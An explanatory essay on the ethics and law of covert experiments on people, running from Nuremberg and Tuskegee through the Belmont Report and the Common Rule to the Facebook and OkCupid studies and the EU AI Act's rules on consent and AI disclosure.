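# Covert Experiments on People: Consent, Deception and the Boundary with Manipulation

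## What a covert experiment is and where the rules came from

In a covert experiment, someone deliberately changes what people see or hear to learn from their reactions, without telling them that a test is under way. For example, the managers of an online shop might want to know whether "Free delivery" or "Delivered by Friday" sells more shoes. Without telling customers, they use software that shows a randomly chosen half of them one message and the other half the other, then counts the orders from each group.

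Suppose the shop has always used "Free delivery". The customers who still see it are the control group, and those who see the new message are the treatment group. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for the message and chance differences, so the managers can attribute a difference in orders to the wording. A human subject is a person whom a researcher studies by doing something to them or collecting information about them. Customers in the control group are also human subjects because their purchases are used in the comparison, even though nothing has changed for them.

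Businesses call this an A/B test. Quin, Weyns and colleagues (2023), in *A/B Testing*, a review of 141 studies, define it as a comparison of two variants of a piece of software on the ordinary users of a live system. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which puts Microsoft at about 100,000 and Meta in the hundreds of thousands. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), writing from inside three of the companies, reported in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that a visitor to Bing, Google or LinkedIn was in tens of experiments at once. Much of this testing concerns routine matters such as page speed and font colours, though one small change to the titles of advertisements on Bing was worth over $100 million a year.

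Some tests bear more directly on what people think and learn. The media site Upworthy compared headlines on its readers, and researchers later collected 32,487 of these tests in a public archive. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction* that a technical fault had probably stopped the site from assigning headlines at random in up to 7,004 of them, or 22 percent. If so, those tests used readers without yielding a sound comparison. The developers of Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schools, also run live experiments. They mostly assign versions by conversation, so a pupil may get version A in one chat and version B in the next (*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, 2026).

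### Silence, hidden purposes and falsehoods

People often say "deception" for three different things, and much of the quarrel over covert experiments comes from mixing them up.

One way to keep an experiment covert is simply not to announce it. The shoe shop does this. Both of its messages are true, and the only thing the customer doesn't know is that someone is comparing the two messages.

Researchers sometimes hide the purpose of a test from people who have agreed to join it. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* gives an example from the study of language. A researcher wants to know whether people recognise words with two unrelated meanings, like "bank", faster than words with two related ones, like "chicken". The volunteers know they are in a study, but the researcher does not tell them beforehand which words matter or why, because that could change how they respond.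 He should generally tell them afterwards.

An experiment can also involve stating falsehoods. If the shop tells half its customers that only two pairs are left when the warehouse is full, it has lied to them, and putting up a notice about the test would not change that. Researchers can lie even to volunteers who know they are in a study, as Stanley Milgram did in his obedience experiments of the 1960s.

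Trott distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure. Yet when he discusses an unannounced study on an internet forum, he treats the users' ignorance of it as enough to show that they were deceived. His conclusion still holds because the study also used invented identities. Without those, he would have needed a further argument to show that not telling the users about the study deceived them.

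Informed consent is a voluntary agreement to take part, given by someone who is able to decide and understands what matters about the study. Debriefing means telling participants after a study what the researchers did to them and why, and correcting any false beliefs the study gave them. Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, by exploiting weaknesses or by going unnoticed, rather than by giving reasons, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The lie about the last two pairs of shoes looks like manipulation even if nobody counts the orders to measure its effect.

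### Nuremberg, Helsinki and Tuskegee

The rules come from medicine, and from cases of severe abuse. In December 1946 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg began trying 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, for murder and torture during experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. It convicted 16 and sentenced seven of them to death. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) recounts the defence lawyers' argument that other countries had also run dangerous experiments on prisoners, including American studies of malaria. Andrew Ivy, a physiologist who testified for the prosecution, defended the malaria studies by arguing that the prisoners had volunteered. But he admitted that no written principles of research had existed in the United States or elsewhere before December 1946, and that the American Medical Association had drawn up its own for the trial.

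In August 1947, the judges at Nuremberg set out ten principles for experiments on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must choose without "force, fraud, deceit, duress" or other constraint, and must know beforehand the "nature, duration, and purpose" of the experiment. Taken literally, this rules out experimenting on people without their knowledge, hiding the purpose from them, and lying to them. The ninth principle gives subjects the right to stop, which they cannot use if they don't know they are in an experiment.

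The judges made no exception for trivial experiments, but they had none before them, and how far their words should apply to a change of headline is debatable. The Code has always been weak as law. Shuster notes that in fifty years no nation had adopted it in full, and no major medical association had adopted it in full as its code of ethics. However, its requirement for consent entered international law through Article 7 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

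The medical profession wrote its own code, the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association first issued in 1964. Shuster describes its successive versions as attempts to supplement consent with peer review and, in research combined with treatment, even to make peer review the central principle in place of consent. The idea that a committee's approval might sometimes replace the subject's own has persisted since. The Association adopted the current version in October 2024, after a revision that took 30 months, according to its *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024). The Declaration still deals with medical research, including research on identifiable human material or data, according to the preamble to the Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), so it doesn't cover a shop that compares delivery messages.

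The case that did most to bring about binding rules in the United States began in 1932, when the Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, started recording the course of untreated syphilis in Black men. It enrolled 600 men, 399 with the disease and 201 without, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments that included syphilis, anaemia and fatigue, and gave them free examinations, meals and burial insurance. The supposed treatment consisted of rubs, tonics and aspirin, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to the men.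 The study went on until 1972, when an Associated Press story exposed it.

Tuskegee was closer to a long observation than an experiment, because the doctors did not infect anyone or assign men to groups at random. But it combined every kind of secrecy: the men did not know they were in a study, nobody told them its purpose, and what the researchers did tell them was false. The deception also gave the men less reason to seek treatment elsewhere, because they believed they were already receiving it.

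The official panel that reviewed the study called it "ethically unjustified" because, as quoted by the CDC, the results were "disproportionately meager" compared with the known risks. By itself, this weighing of risks and benefits leaves open whether the same lies would have been acceptable if they had produced better data. A theory of research ethics has to answer that question. The government settled a lawsuit for $10 million in 1974, and President Clinton apologised in 1997.

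Congress responded with the *National Research Act* (1974), which set up a national commission of eleven members to identify the ethical principles that should underlie research on human subjects. Exactly five members had to have experience of such research. The Act also told the health secretary to require a review board, a committee that examines research on people in order to protect their rights, from every institution that applied for a grant for such research under the public health laws. The requirement therefore covered only institutions that sought federal money. Congress evidently saw the gap, since it asked the commission to find out whether people in research outside the secretary's authority needed protection too.

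### The Belmont Report

The commission's report takes its name from the Smithsonian's Belmont Conference Center, where the commissioners met for four days in February 1976. The government published the report in the Federal Register in April 1979, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commissioners wanted principles more general than the existing codes, because specific rules conflict with one another and are hard to apply to complicated cases. They settled on three principles and tied each to a practice.

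| Principle | What it asks | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able | Informed consent |
| Beneficence | Do no harm; make benefits as large and harms as small as possible | Assessment of risks and benefits |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Fair selection of subjects |

Respect for persons bears most directly on secrecy. The commissioners wrote that one way of failing to respect people is to withhold, without compelling reasons, information they need for a considered judgment. A covert experimenter withholds such information and must therefore give compelling reasons for doing so. For the commissioners, consent requires that subjects have the information, understand it and agree freely. They thought medicine's customary standards of disclosure were too low for research,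 because subjects take on risks for the sake of knowledge rather than because they need care, and may want to know much more than patients do.

Under beneficence, a reviewer has to judge how likely a harm is separately from how bad it would be, and ask whether the study needs human subjects at all. Harm to the subjects normally carries special weight against benefits to everybody else. Society's interest in the results can sometimes justify the risks by itself, but only if the subjects' rights have been protected. This condition settles a question the Tuskegee verdict left open, because it means good data cannot justify violating subjects' rights.

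The principle of justice concerns who the subjects are and why researchers chose them. The commissioners cited Tuskegee, where poor rural Black men bore the burden of research on a disease that also affected other people, and warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate. This warning is awkward for internet tests, whose subjects are usually whoever happens to be using the product.

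The commissioners allowed some concealment where full information would spoil the results, on three conditions. The first is that "incomplete disclosure is truly necessary to accomplish the goals of the research". They added that reviewers should distinguish studies that disclosure would ruin from studies where it would only inconvenience the investigator. The researcher in Trott's example probably meets this test, since volunteers who knew which words mattered might answer differently. A shop that doesn't tell customers about an experiment because notices annoy them does not meet it.

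The second condition is that there be "no undisclosed risks to subjects that are more than minimal", roughly the risks of ordinary life. A researcher may withhold the hypothesis but not a serious danger, and may never hide a risk to get people to cooperate. The third condition is an adequate plan to debrief subjects "when appropriate", which leaves much to the reviewer's judgment, and to let them know the results. The commissioners also required that researchers always answer subjects' direct questions about the research truthfully.

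How much of this applies to a covert experiment is less clear than later appeals to Belmont suggest. The passage concerns people who have been invited to take part and know that some features will stay hidden until the end. That describes the word study but not the shop, whose customers have not been invited and cannot ask a direct question about a test they have never heard of. One can read total silence as an extreme case of incomplete disclosure and hold it to the same conditions, but the commissioners did not say this, and they did not separately permit telling subjects falsehoods. In a footnote, they also set aside "social experimentation", whose problems they thought might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and left it to a successor body.

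### The order of the questions

Anyone judging a covert experiment has several questions to answer, and the last is how valuable the results are, because someone already convinced of their value will tend to see consent as an obstacle.

1. Which rules, if any, bind the people running the test? This turns on who they are, who pays them and whether the law counts their activity as research.
2. Do they need the subjects' consent, or may a review board waive it or accept something in its place?
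3. Does the test rely on silence, on a hidden purpose or on falsehoods? If it relies on falsehoods, does anything permit them, and what must the subjects learn afterwards?
4. Is the treatment itself manipulation, so that it would wrong people even if nobody were measuring the effect?
5. Is the knowledge worth the harm and the loss of trust, and could the researchers get it in some more open way?

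## Deciding which rules bind a test

In the United States, the first policy to check is the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects. It is called "common" because many federal bodies follow the same text, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, according to the legal guide Health Information & the Law. The HHS version is Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually cited as 45 CFR 46. Its current wording dates from a January 2017 revision, set out in *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2017).

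The Common Rule covers far fewer human experiments than people often assume. Four questions determine whether it binds a particular test, and most covert experiments fall outside it because of the answer to one of them.

### Four questions under the Common Rule

The first question is whether the test is research. The regulation defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", as quoted in the University of North Carolina's glossary entry *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*. Whether a test qualifies depends on what the investigator set out to learn, not on how risky the treatment is or how many people receive it. The regulation also explicitly excludes some activities, including journalism and oral history when they focus on the specific individuals they collect information about, as the University of Portland's *Research* explains.

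The next question is whether the research involves human subjects. It does if the investigator obtains information about living people by intervening in their lives or interacting with them, and then uses or analyses it. Changing someone's surroundings for research is an intervention, so altering a web page is enough. Research without any contact also involves human subjects if the investigator works with private information that identifies them. But an investigator who receives only anonymous totals from another person's experiment has no human subjects, which mattered a great deal at Cornell.

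Funding also matters, because the rule applies to research that a federal department conducts or supports. An institution that takes federal money must give the department an assurance that it will comply, and must certify that a review board has approved the study. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows the research to begin "under no condition" until the department has received that certification. Many universities hold all their research to the same standard, whoever pays for it. A company without federal money has usually made no such promise, though federal rules can still apply if it wants approval for a drug or medical device.

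Finally, the research may be exempt. The exemption that sounds most useful to a covert experimenter covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and unlikely to offend, but it requires subjects to agree beforehand. The Social Security Administration's version of the rule gives the examples of playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions. If the researchers will mislead subjects about the purpose, the subjects must also agree to being misled. A shop that tells its customers nothing therefore cannot use this exemption, however harmless its messages are. SACHRP, an advisory committee to HHS, defended the exemption in *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) on the ground that review adds little when the risk is low and people's prior agreement respects their autonomy.

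Another exemption covers normal educational practices in schools and does not require such agreement. It might cover comparisons of two tutoring methods, like the ones Khanmigo's developers run. If no exemption applies, a board has to review the study, though it may waive consent under certain conditions.

### The same test at a university and in a shop

Suppose a psychologist with a federal grant asks the shoe shop to compare "Free delivery" with "Delivered by Friday" to test her theory about how people weigh money against certainty, and she wants to publish the results. She needs a review board because her study is research, the customers are human subjects, federal money supports it, and nobody has agreed beforehand to take part.

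The managers could run the same comparison without her. They can argue that it is not research, since they want to know which message sells more of their own shoes. Even if it is research, the Common Rule does not bind them, because they have no federal money and have not promised to follow it.

The customers see the same screens and spend the same money in both cases. The psychologist could reasonably be held to a higher standard because the public is paying for her work and her university's reputation may make people trust her. These are reasons to attach conditions to her grant, but they don't show that the managers' customers need less protection than hers.

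One experiment can also serve both purposes. A company may test a product change and then find that the results would interest scientists, or scientists may suggest a test that the company wants anyway. Something like this happened at Facebook.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) asked whether people who see fewer happy or unhappy posts start to write differently. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student there at the time of the study.

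Facebook's users have more posts from friends than they can read, so the company's software chooses which ones appear in each person's News Feed. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Kramer altered that choice for 689,003 people who used the site in English. A program counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word. In one experiment, each positive post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, depending on the user's account number. A parallel experiment did the same with negative posts. The omitted posts remained on the friends' own pages, and the experiments did not affect private messages.

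Each experiment had its own control group, whose members also had a similar share of posts hidden from their feeds at random. The experimenters needed two control groups because positive words appeared in 46.8 percent of posts and negative words in only 22.4 percent.

After the outcry, Kramer described the treatment as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content", in a statement reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). That description is hard to accept in the case of users who had a 90 percent chance of losing each positive post, because they would have missed about 42 percent of their whole feed on an average viewing.

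But the effects were tiny. When positive posts disappeared, people wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand than their control group, and about four more negative words in every ten thousand. When negative posts disappeared, they wrote about seven fewer negative words and six more positive words in every ten thousand. They also wrote 3.3 percent fewer words overall when positive posts were missing, and 0.3 percent fewer when negative posts were missing.

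Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the ordinary spread among people. By convention, 0.2 is small. The largest effects Kramer and colleagues reported were 0.02. They gave the smallest as 0.001, which is probably a misprint for 0.01. Calculating it from its test statistic and the group sizes gives about 0.01, and the same calculation reproduces their other three figures.

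"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" reports small effects but argues that they matter at Facebook's scale, where even a d of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is a fair argument, but it applies to harm as well. If the effect is big enough to matter for public health, as the paper suggests, someone should have asked beforehand whether it could hurt anyone.

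Whether emotions spread is also less certain than the study's title suggests. The program counted words, so it would treat "not happy" as positive. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes a critic named Grohol, who thought the researchers "put too much faith in the tools they're using". People may also have only copied the tone of what they read. The researchers replied that copying can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words, but this reply depends on the two weakest of their four results.

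### Who reviewed the Facebook study

Cornell's review board never assessed the experiment as university research. According to Cornell's statement, quoted by The Laboratorium, Facebook had carried out the research independently, and Hancock "had access only to results", never to any data. The board therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people. A later version of the statement, in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014), narrowed the claim about data to "individual, identifiable data".

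The authors had given the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a different reason: Facebook ran the experiment "for internal purposes". The paper gives this some support, since it describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, which is a question about the product. But the rest of the paper is about emotional contagion, and the authors presented it as a contribution to a scientific dispute.

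Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, told journalists that the authors had reported approval from their university's board, which regarded the data as a "pre-existing dataset" because Facebook adjusts feeds all the time. She had been concerned about the ethics, but she had chaired a review board for ten years and thought the journal should not second-guess another one. Somewhere between Cornell, the authors and the journal, a decision that the study needed no review was mistaken for approval.

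Michelle Meyer, a scholar of research ethics, agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require its board to review the study, as VentureBeat's *Cornell University* reported. Her reading is sound if the need for review depends on whether a university's own people intervened with the subjects or obtained identifiable data about them. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and Cornell conceded that its two researchers took part in "initial discussions". Other experts quoted in Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* saw a grey area. On Cornell's reading, a professor can help design an experiment, leave a company to run it, and then write up the results without the review he would have needed to run it himself.

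The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, responded in July 2014 by attaching a formal notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, to the article. He noted that the authors had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. He wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He stood by the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

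Verma was right about the law, but that is an odd way to apply a journal's own policy. PNAS required authors to confirm that all participants in human experiments had given informed consent. A journal can require consent even when a federal agency doesn't. Exempting private companies gives academics a reason to let companies collect data for them.

Facebook ran the experiment first, the university then looked only at what its own researchers had done, and the journal relied on the university. Neither the university nor the journal has published an assessment of the treatment, and Facebook has not published one from its own unspecified internal review. Facebook apologised in October 2014.

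### OkCupid's false match scores

Four weeks after the outcry over Facebook began, the dating site OkCupid disclosed more blatant experiments of its own. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a post on the company's blog, Rudder (2014) wrote, "If you use the Internet, you're the subject of hundreds of experiments", and described some of OkCupid's.

Two of them involved hiding true information. In January 2013 OkCupid removed every photograph from the site for seven hours to promote an app for blind dates, and compared the day with a normal Tuesday. When the pictures came back, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations, and many of those conversations tapered off. In another test, the company sometimes hid the text of people's profiles, and found that the text made very little difference to how others rated those people.

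In the third experiment, OkCupid lied to users about their match scores. The site gives each pair of users a percentage meant to predict how well they will get on, and Rudder wondered whether it worked only because people believed in it. The company took pairs with a true score of 30 percent and told them it was 90. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counts as a real conversation. The company then told well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. Pairs did best when they were well matched and were told so.

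As one reader commented under the post, four messages may show only that people trusted the score enough to keep writing to someone who bored them. Rudder wrote that the company gave users the correct percentages after the experiment. This was better than leaving them deceived, but some had already missed conversations because OkCupid had told them they were a poor match.

During its test, Facebook showed users a selection of real posts, as it always had, whereas OkCupid gave users false information about how well they matched, which was what they had come to the site to find out. The Common Rule applied to neither test because neither had federal funding. Any rule against what OkCupid did would have to come from consumer protection law.

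### Consumer and data protection law

American consumer law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The campaign group EPIC's *Consumer Cases* page treats the Facebook study as a matter for this law. European law on unfair commercial practices similarly bars traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to change what they decide to buy. Neither law depends on whether the business was running an experiment.

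Consumer law gives a very different result from the Common Rule. It applies to the shoe shop's lie about the last two pairs whether or not anyone counts the orders. It provides little ground for objecting if the shop compares its two true delivery messages without telling customers, although every customer is then a subject in an undisclosed test. OkCupid's false scores look open to challenge under consumer law, especially where they might have led someone to pay for the service.

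Data protection law governs the use of personal data, so it applies more directly to counting a test's results than to the treatment itself. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that uses data about identifiable people must have a legal basis, such as their consent or its own legitimate interests, and must tell them what the data is for. A general line in a privacy notice about improving the service may be enough for the delivery messages, but it would be a poor basis for a study of people's moods.

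### What the EU forbids AI systems to do

Unlike these two bodies of law, the EU's AI Act was written with AI in mind. Its Article 5(1)(a) could prohibit a covert experiment directly, but only if all of the article's several elements are present. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the wording.

The rule applies only if someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and the system employs subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A false match score that employees typed in by hand might not meet the second condition, because people would be doing the deceiving, whereas a chatbot instructed to invent a life story would meet it.

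The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, a developer can't avoid the rule by showing that he didn't intend any distortion. The distortion must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is usually difficult to prove, but a randomised experiment is designed to measure it. If 12 percent of the treatment group buy something and only 8 percent of the control group do, that is good evidence that the treatment changed some people's decisions, even if nobody can tell whose.

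Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to that person, someone else or a group, or be reasonably likely to. Most commercial tests will fall short of this. One fewer positive word in a thousand is not significant harm, nor is a dull exchange of messages with a stranger. The prohibition would be more likely to apply to a chatbot that tested ways of talking people into ruinous loans or out of medical treatment. Because it covers only serious harm caused by trickery, it does not address the complaint that someone experimented on people without asking.

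The European Commission issued guidelines on these prohibitions on 4 February 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts may read "significant harm" more broadly or narrowly than the Commission does.

Classifying a test as research brings duties under the American Common Rule but can remove them under the AI Act, which does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but it still covers tests in the real world, a point the Commission repeats in its guidelines, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A scientist who uses an ordinary commercial chatbot in an experiment will have trouble claiming the scientific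 research exemption, because the chatbot's makers did not develop it solely for research.

### Consent to live testing, and telling people they face an AI

Articles 60 and 61 come much closer to a ban on covert experiments, but only for tests of "high-risk" AI systems on the public before release. The systems covered include those that mark students' work, sort job applicants, judge whether people are creditworthy or try to influence how they vote. Since a 2026 revision of the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, the articles have also covered AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

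A developer who wants to test one of these systems in the real world must submit a plan to the national authority and get it approved. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. The test may last up to six months and be extended once for another six. People must be able to leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them.

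Above all, subjects must give informed consent beforehand. Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, the developer must explain the nature and aims of the test, how long they will take part, and their right to refuse. The consent must be dated and documented, and each person must get a copy. Only law enforcement authorities may test without consent, and only if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case the test must not harm the subjects in any way, and their data must be deleted afterwards.

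Articles 60 and 61 set a stricter standard for consent than the Common Rule, under which a board can sometimes waive it, but they apply only before release. Once a high-risk product is on the market, they don't require its maker to ask users before comparing two versions of it, which is when companies do most of their A/B testing. A company that makes an ordinary chatbot, which isn't high-risk, needs no consent under these articles at any stage.

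Article 50 sets a more modest requirement for a much wider range of systems. Providers must design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that those people are told, by the time of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This would rule out an experiment that depends on passing a chatbot off as a human, but not one that tests two personalities of an openly artificial chatbot, because the article doesn't require telling people that a comparison is under way.

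The Omnibus changed several of the Act's dates. It entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

| Provision | What it deals with | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation and deception | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Telling people that they face an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
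| Articles 60 and 61 | Live tests of unreleased high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties for high-risk systems | Safety, documentation and oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

The extra time for marking content has caused some confusion, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, makes clear that it doesn't extend to the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Because of the gap between the last two rows, a developer who would rather not ask for consent may be able, until December 2027, to release a high-risk system without meeting the main requirements and then test it on its users.

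A recent stunt shows how these rules would work. Between October and December 2025, six people at a start-up called Humanity Protocol created four fake Tinder profiles and used AI software to chat with 296 real users, according to MPost's *Humanity Protocol Experiment Reveals How AI Can Bypass KYC* (2026). Forty users agreed to a date, and those who turned up at a restaurant in Lisbon learned what had happened and got a free dinner. The company, which sells ways to prove that someone is human, wanted to show how easily AI can fool people.

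MPost repeats the company's assurance that nobody suffered emotional harm but gives no evidence for it. Its report, which reads like publicity, mentions no outside review and no message to the other 256 people. The Common Rule would not have applied. Article 5(1)(a) was already in force, and the deception was plain, but a wasted evening probably doesn't amount to the significant harm that the article requires. Article 50 did not yet apply, but if the company did the same today, it would have to explain why it built software to chat with strangers without telling them they were talking to software.

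### How consistently review boards decide

The evidence on the reliability of university review boards is not encouraging. That weakens the case for similar boards at companies, which many people supported after reading about the Facebook and OkCupid experiments.

In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described seeking approval for the same study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 put it before the full committee and one rejected it as too risky. Some variation is reasonable, since local patients and circumstances differ, but the board that exempted the study and the board that rejected it can hardly both have been right.

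Boards can also judge a study by things that have nothing to do with its subjects. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985), in *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research*, sent invented proposals to 157 university boards. The proposals described the same treatment of subjects but differed in the political sensitivity of their topics. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive ones, and the main reason they gave was the political impact of the possible findings. The study is old, and boards reviewing real proposals can ask researchers for changes, which wasn't possible with the invented ones. Still, it suggests that members of a company's board might worry more about which results would embarrass the company than about the welfare of users.

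Review may still prevent some bad experiments, because a researcher who expects to face a committee may drop a bad idea before writing it down. Counting decisions would not reveal this, so neither study shows that review is useless. But because boards disagree, one board's approval is weak evidence that an experiment is acceptable. Fiske deferred to what she thought was Cornell's approval, but Cornell had not judged the experiment.

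### Proposals for companies

The mildest proposal is for companies to set up their own review boards. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), published a year before the Facebook controversy, the law professor Ryan Calo suggested that firms that study their customers set up small committees to apply principles like those of the Belmont Report. Facebook later moved in this direction. Kramer said in his statement, reproduced by The Laboratorium, that the company's review practices had changed a good deal since 2012 and would change further in response to the criticism.

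An internal board can act fast and understands the product, but its members work for the company whose plans they judge, and they usually judge them in private. University boards also belong to the institutions they oversee, but federal rules require them to have at least one outside member. A company that sets up its own board could choose not to include one.

In 2019 US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer proposed stronger rules in the DETOUR (Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction) bill. It would have required online services with more than 100 million users to get each user's informed consent before dividing people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. These companies would also have had to set up independent review boards and regularly tell users about the experiments they were in. Congress did not pass the bill or the version its sponsors reintroduced in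 2021.

A company that runs 100,000 experiments a year starts about 270 a day, too many for any review board to read with care. The company could instead approve routine tests, such as those of fonts, as a class and send the board only the tests that state falsehoods, aim to change people's moods or involve children. However, the DETOUR bill defined behavioural experiments so broadly, as studies of people's observable actions, that it could have required consent even for font tests.

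Another objection is that outside scrutiny punishes the firms that publish. Facebook's study became notorious because it appeared in a scientific journal, and OkCupid's because Rudder boasted about it. A company that ran the same tests and kept the results private would have had no trouble. The bioethicist Eric Meslin, quoted by Relias Media, warned that going after Facebook "could drive research underground and make it more secretive".

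He was right about the danger, but it comes mostly from rules that depend on publication. Under the Common Rule's definition, a company that shares its findings looks more like a researcher than one that keeps them private. If only journals enforce consent, companies can avoid the requirement by not publishing. A law that applied to what a company does to its users, as the DETOUR bill would have, would remove that advantage, because companies would face review whether or not they published. Enforcement would still depend on someone finding out about secret tests, so the bill's requirement to tell users about them matters as much as its review boards.

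## Asking for consent, waiving it or replacing it

The psychologist who wants to compare delivery messages in the shoe shop has a federal grant, and her study isn't exempt from the Common Rule. She must either get her subjects' consent or persuade a review board that she doesn't need it.

Valid consent requires the capacity to decide, disclosure of what matters about the study, understanding, and voluntary agreement. A small child or someone in a coma lacks the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as permission for someone to do a thing "under a certain description", so a customer who agrees to buy shoes has not agreed to help test a psychologist's theory.

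Nobody can disclose everything, so courts have used three standards for what a person needs to hear: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, and what this particular person would want to know given her values. The Common Rule uses the second standard. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) also requires researchers to put the key information first, explain the purpose and risks, give people a chance to discuss the study, and tell them they may leave at any time without penalty.

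Understanding is harder to secure. Many volunteers in medical trials believe that the trial is designed to benefit them medically, even when the consent form is clear that it isn't. Some philosophers think this misunderstanding invalidates their consent, while others think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. Covert experiments don't meet even the more lenient standard, because they give subjects no such opportunity.

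### Why consent matters

In their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treated consent as autonomous authorisation. A person consents by intentionally authorising someone else to act, while understanding what the act involves and being free of anyone's control. On this account, consent matters because it leaves people in charge of what happens to them.

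The philosopher Onora O'Neill thought autonomy too vague a reason for requiring consent, because people mean many different things by it and not all of them matter much. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill (2003) argued that a better reason to take consent seriously is that it assures people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) developed the idea, arguing that people who consent set aside obligations that others owe them, in controlled and specific ways. For example, a surgeon must not cut people open, but a patient's consent lifts that prohibition for one operation.

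The two accounts differ on whether a harmless covert test needs consent. The shop's customers have not authorised the test, so on Faden and Beauchamp's account the psychologist lacks their consent and needs an excuse for going ahead, even if a weak one would do. On Manson and O'Neill's account, she needs consent only if the test would otherwise breach an obligation. The shop may show either true message to anyone it likes, and nobody is forcing or deceiving the customers, so unless she pries into their private records, there may be no such obligation. Falsely telling customers that only two pairs are left is wrong on both accounts.

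So the disagreement is about whether using people for research without their knowledge wrongs them in itself. One argument that it does is that a customer might dislike the psychologist's theory or funders and would be helping them unknowingly. But people learn from one another without permission all the time, and a market trader who tries two greetings and notices which one draws a crowd has done nothing wrong.

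Autonomy alone doesn't settle when consent is required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who autonomously demands the next available kidney but has no right to jump the queue. We first have to know which matters a person has the right to decide, and it's hard to see how the wording of a shop's website could be one of them. The account of consent as a safeguard against deception and coercion also has a gap. A doctor who has explained a serious risk honestly and clearly ought to explain it again if he finds that the patient has misunderstood it, even though he has neither deceived nor coerced her.

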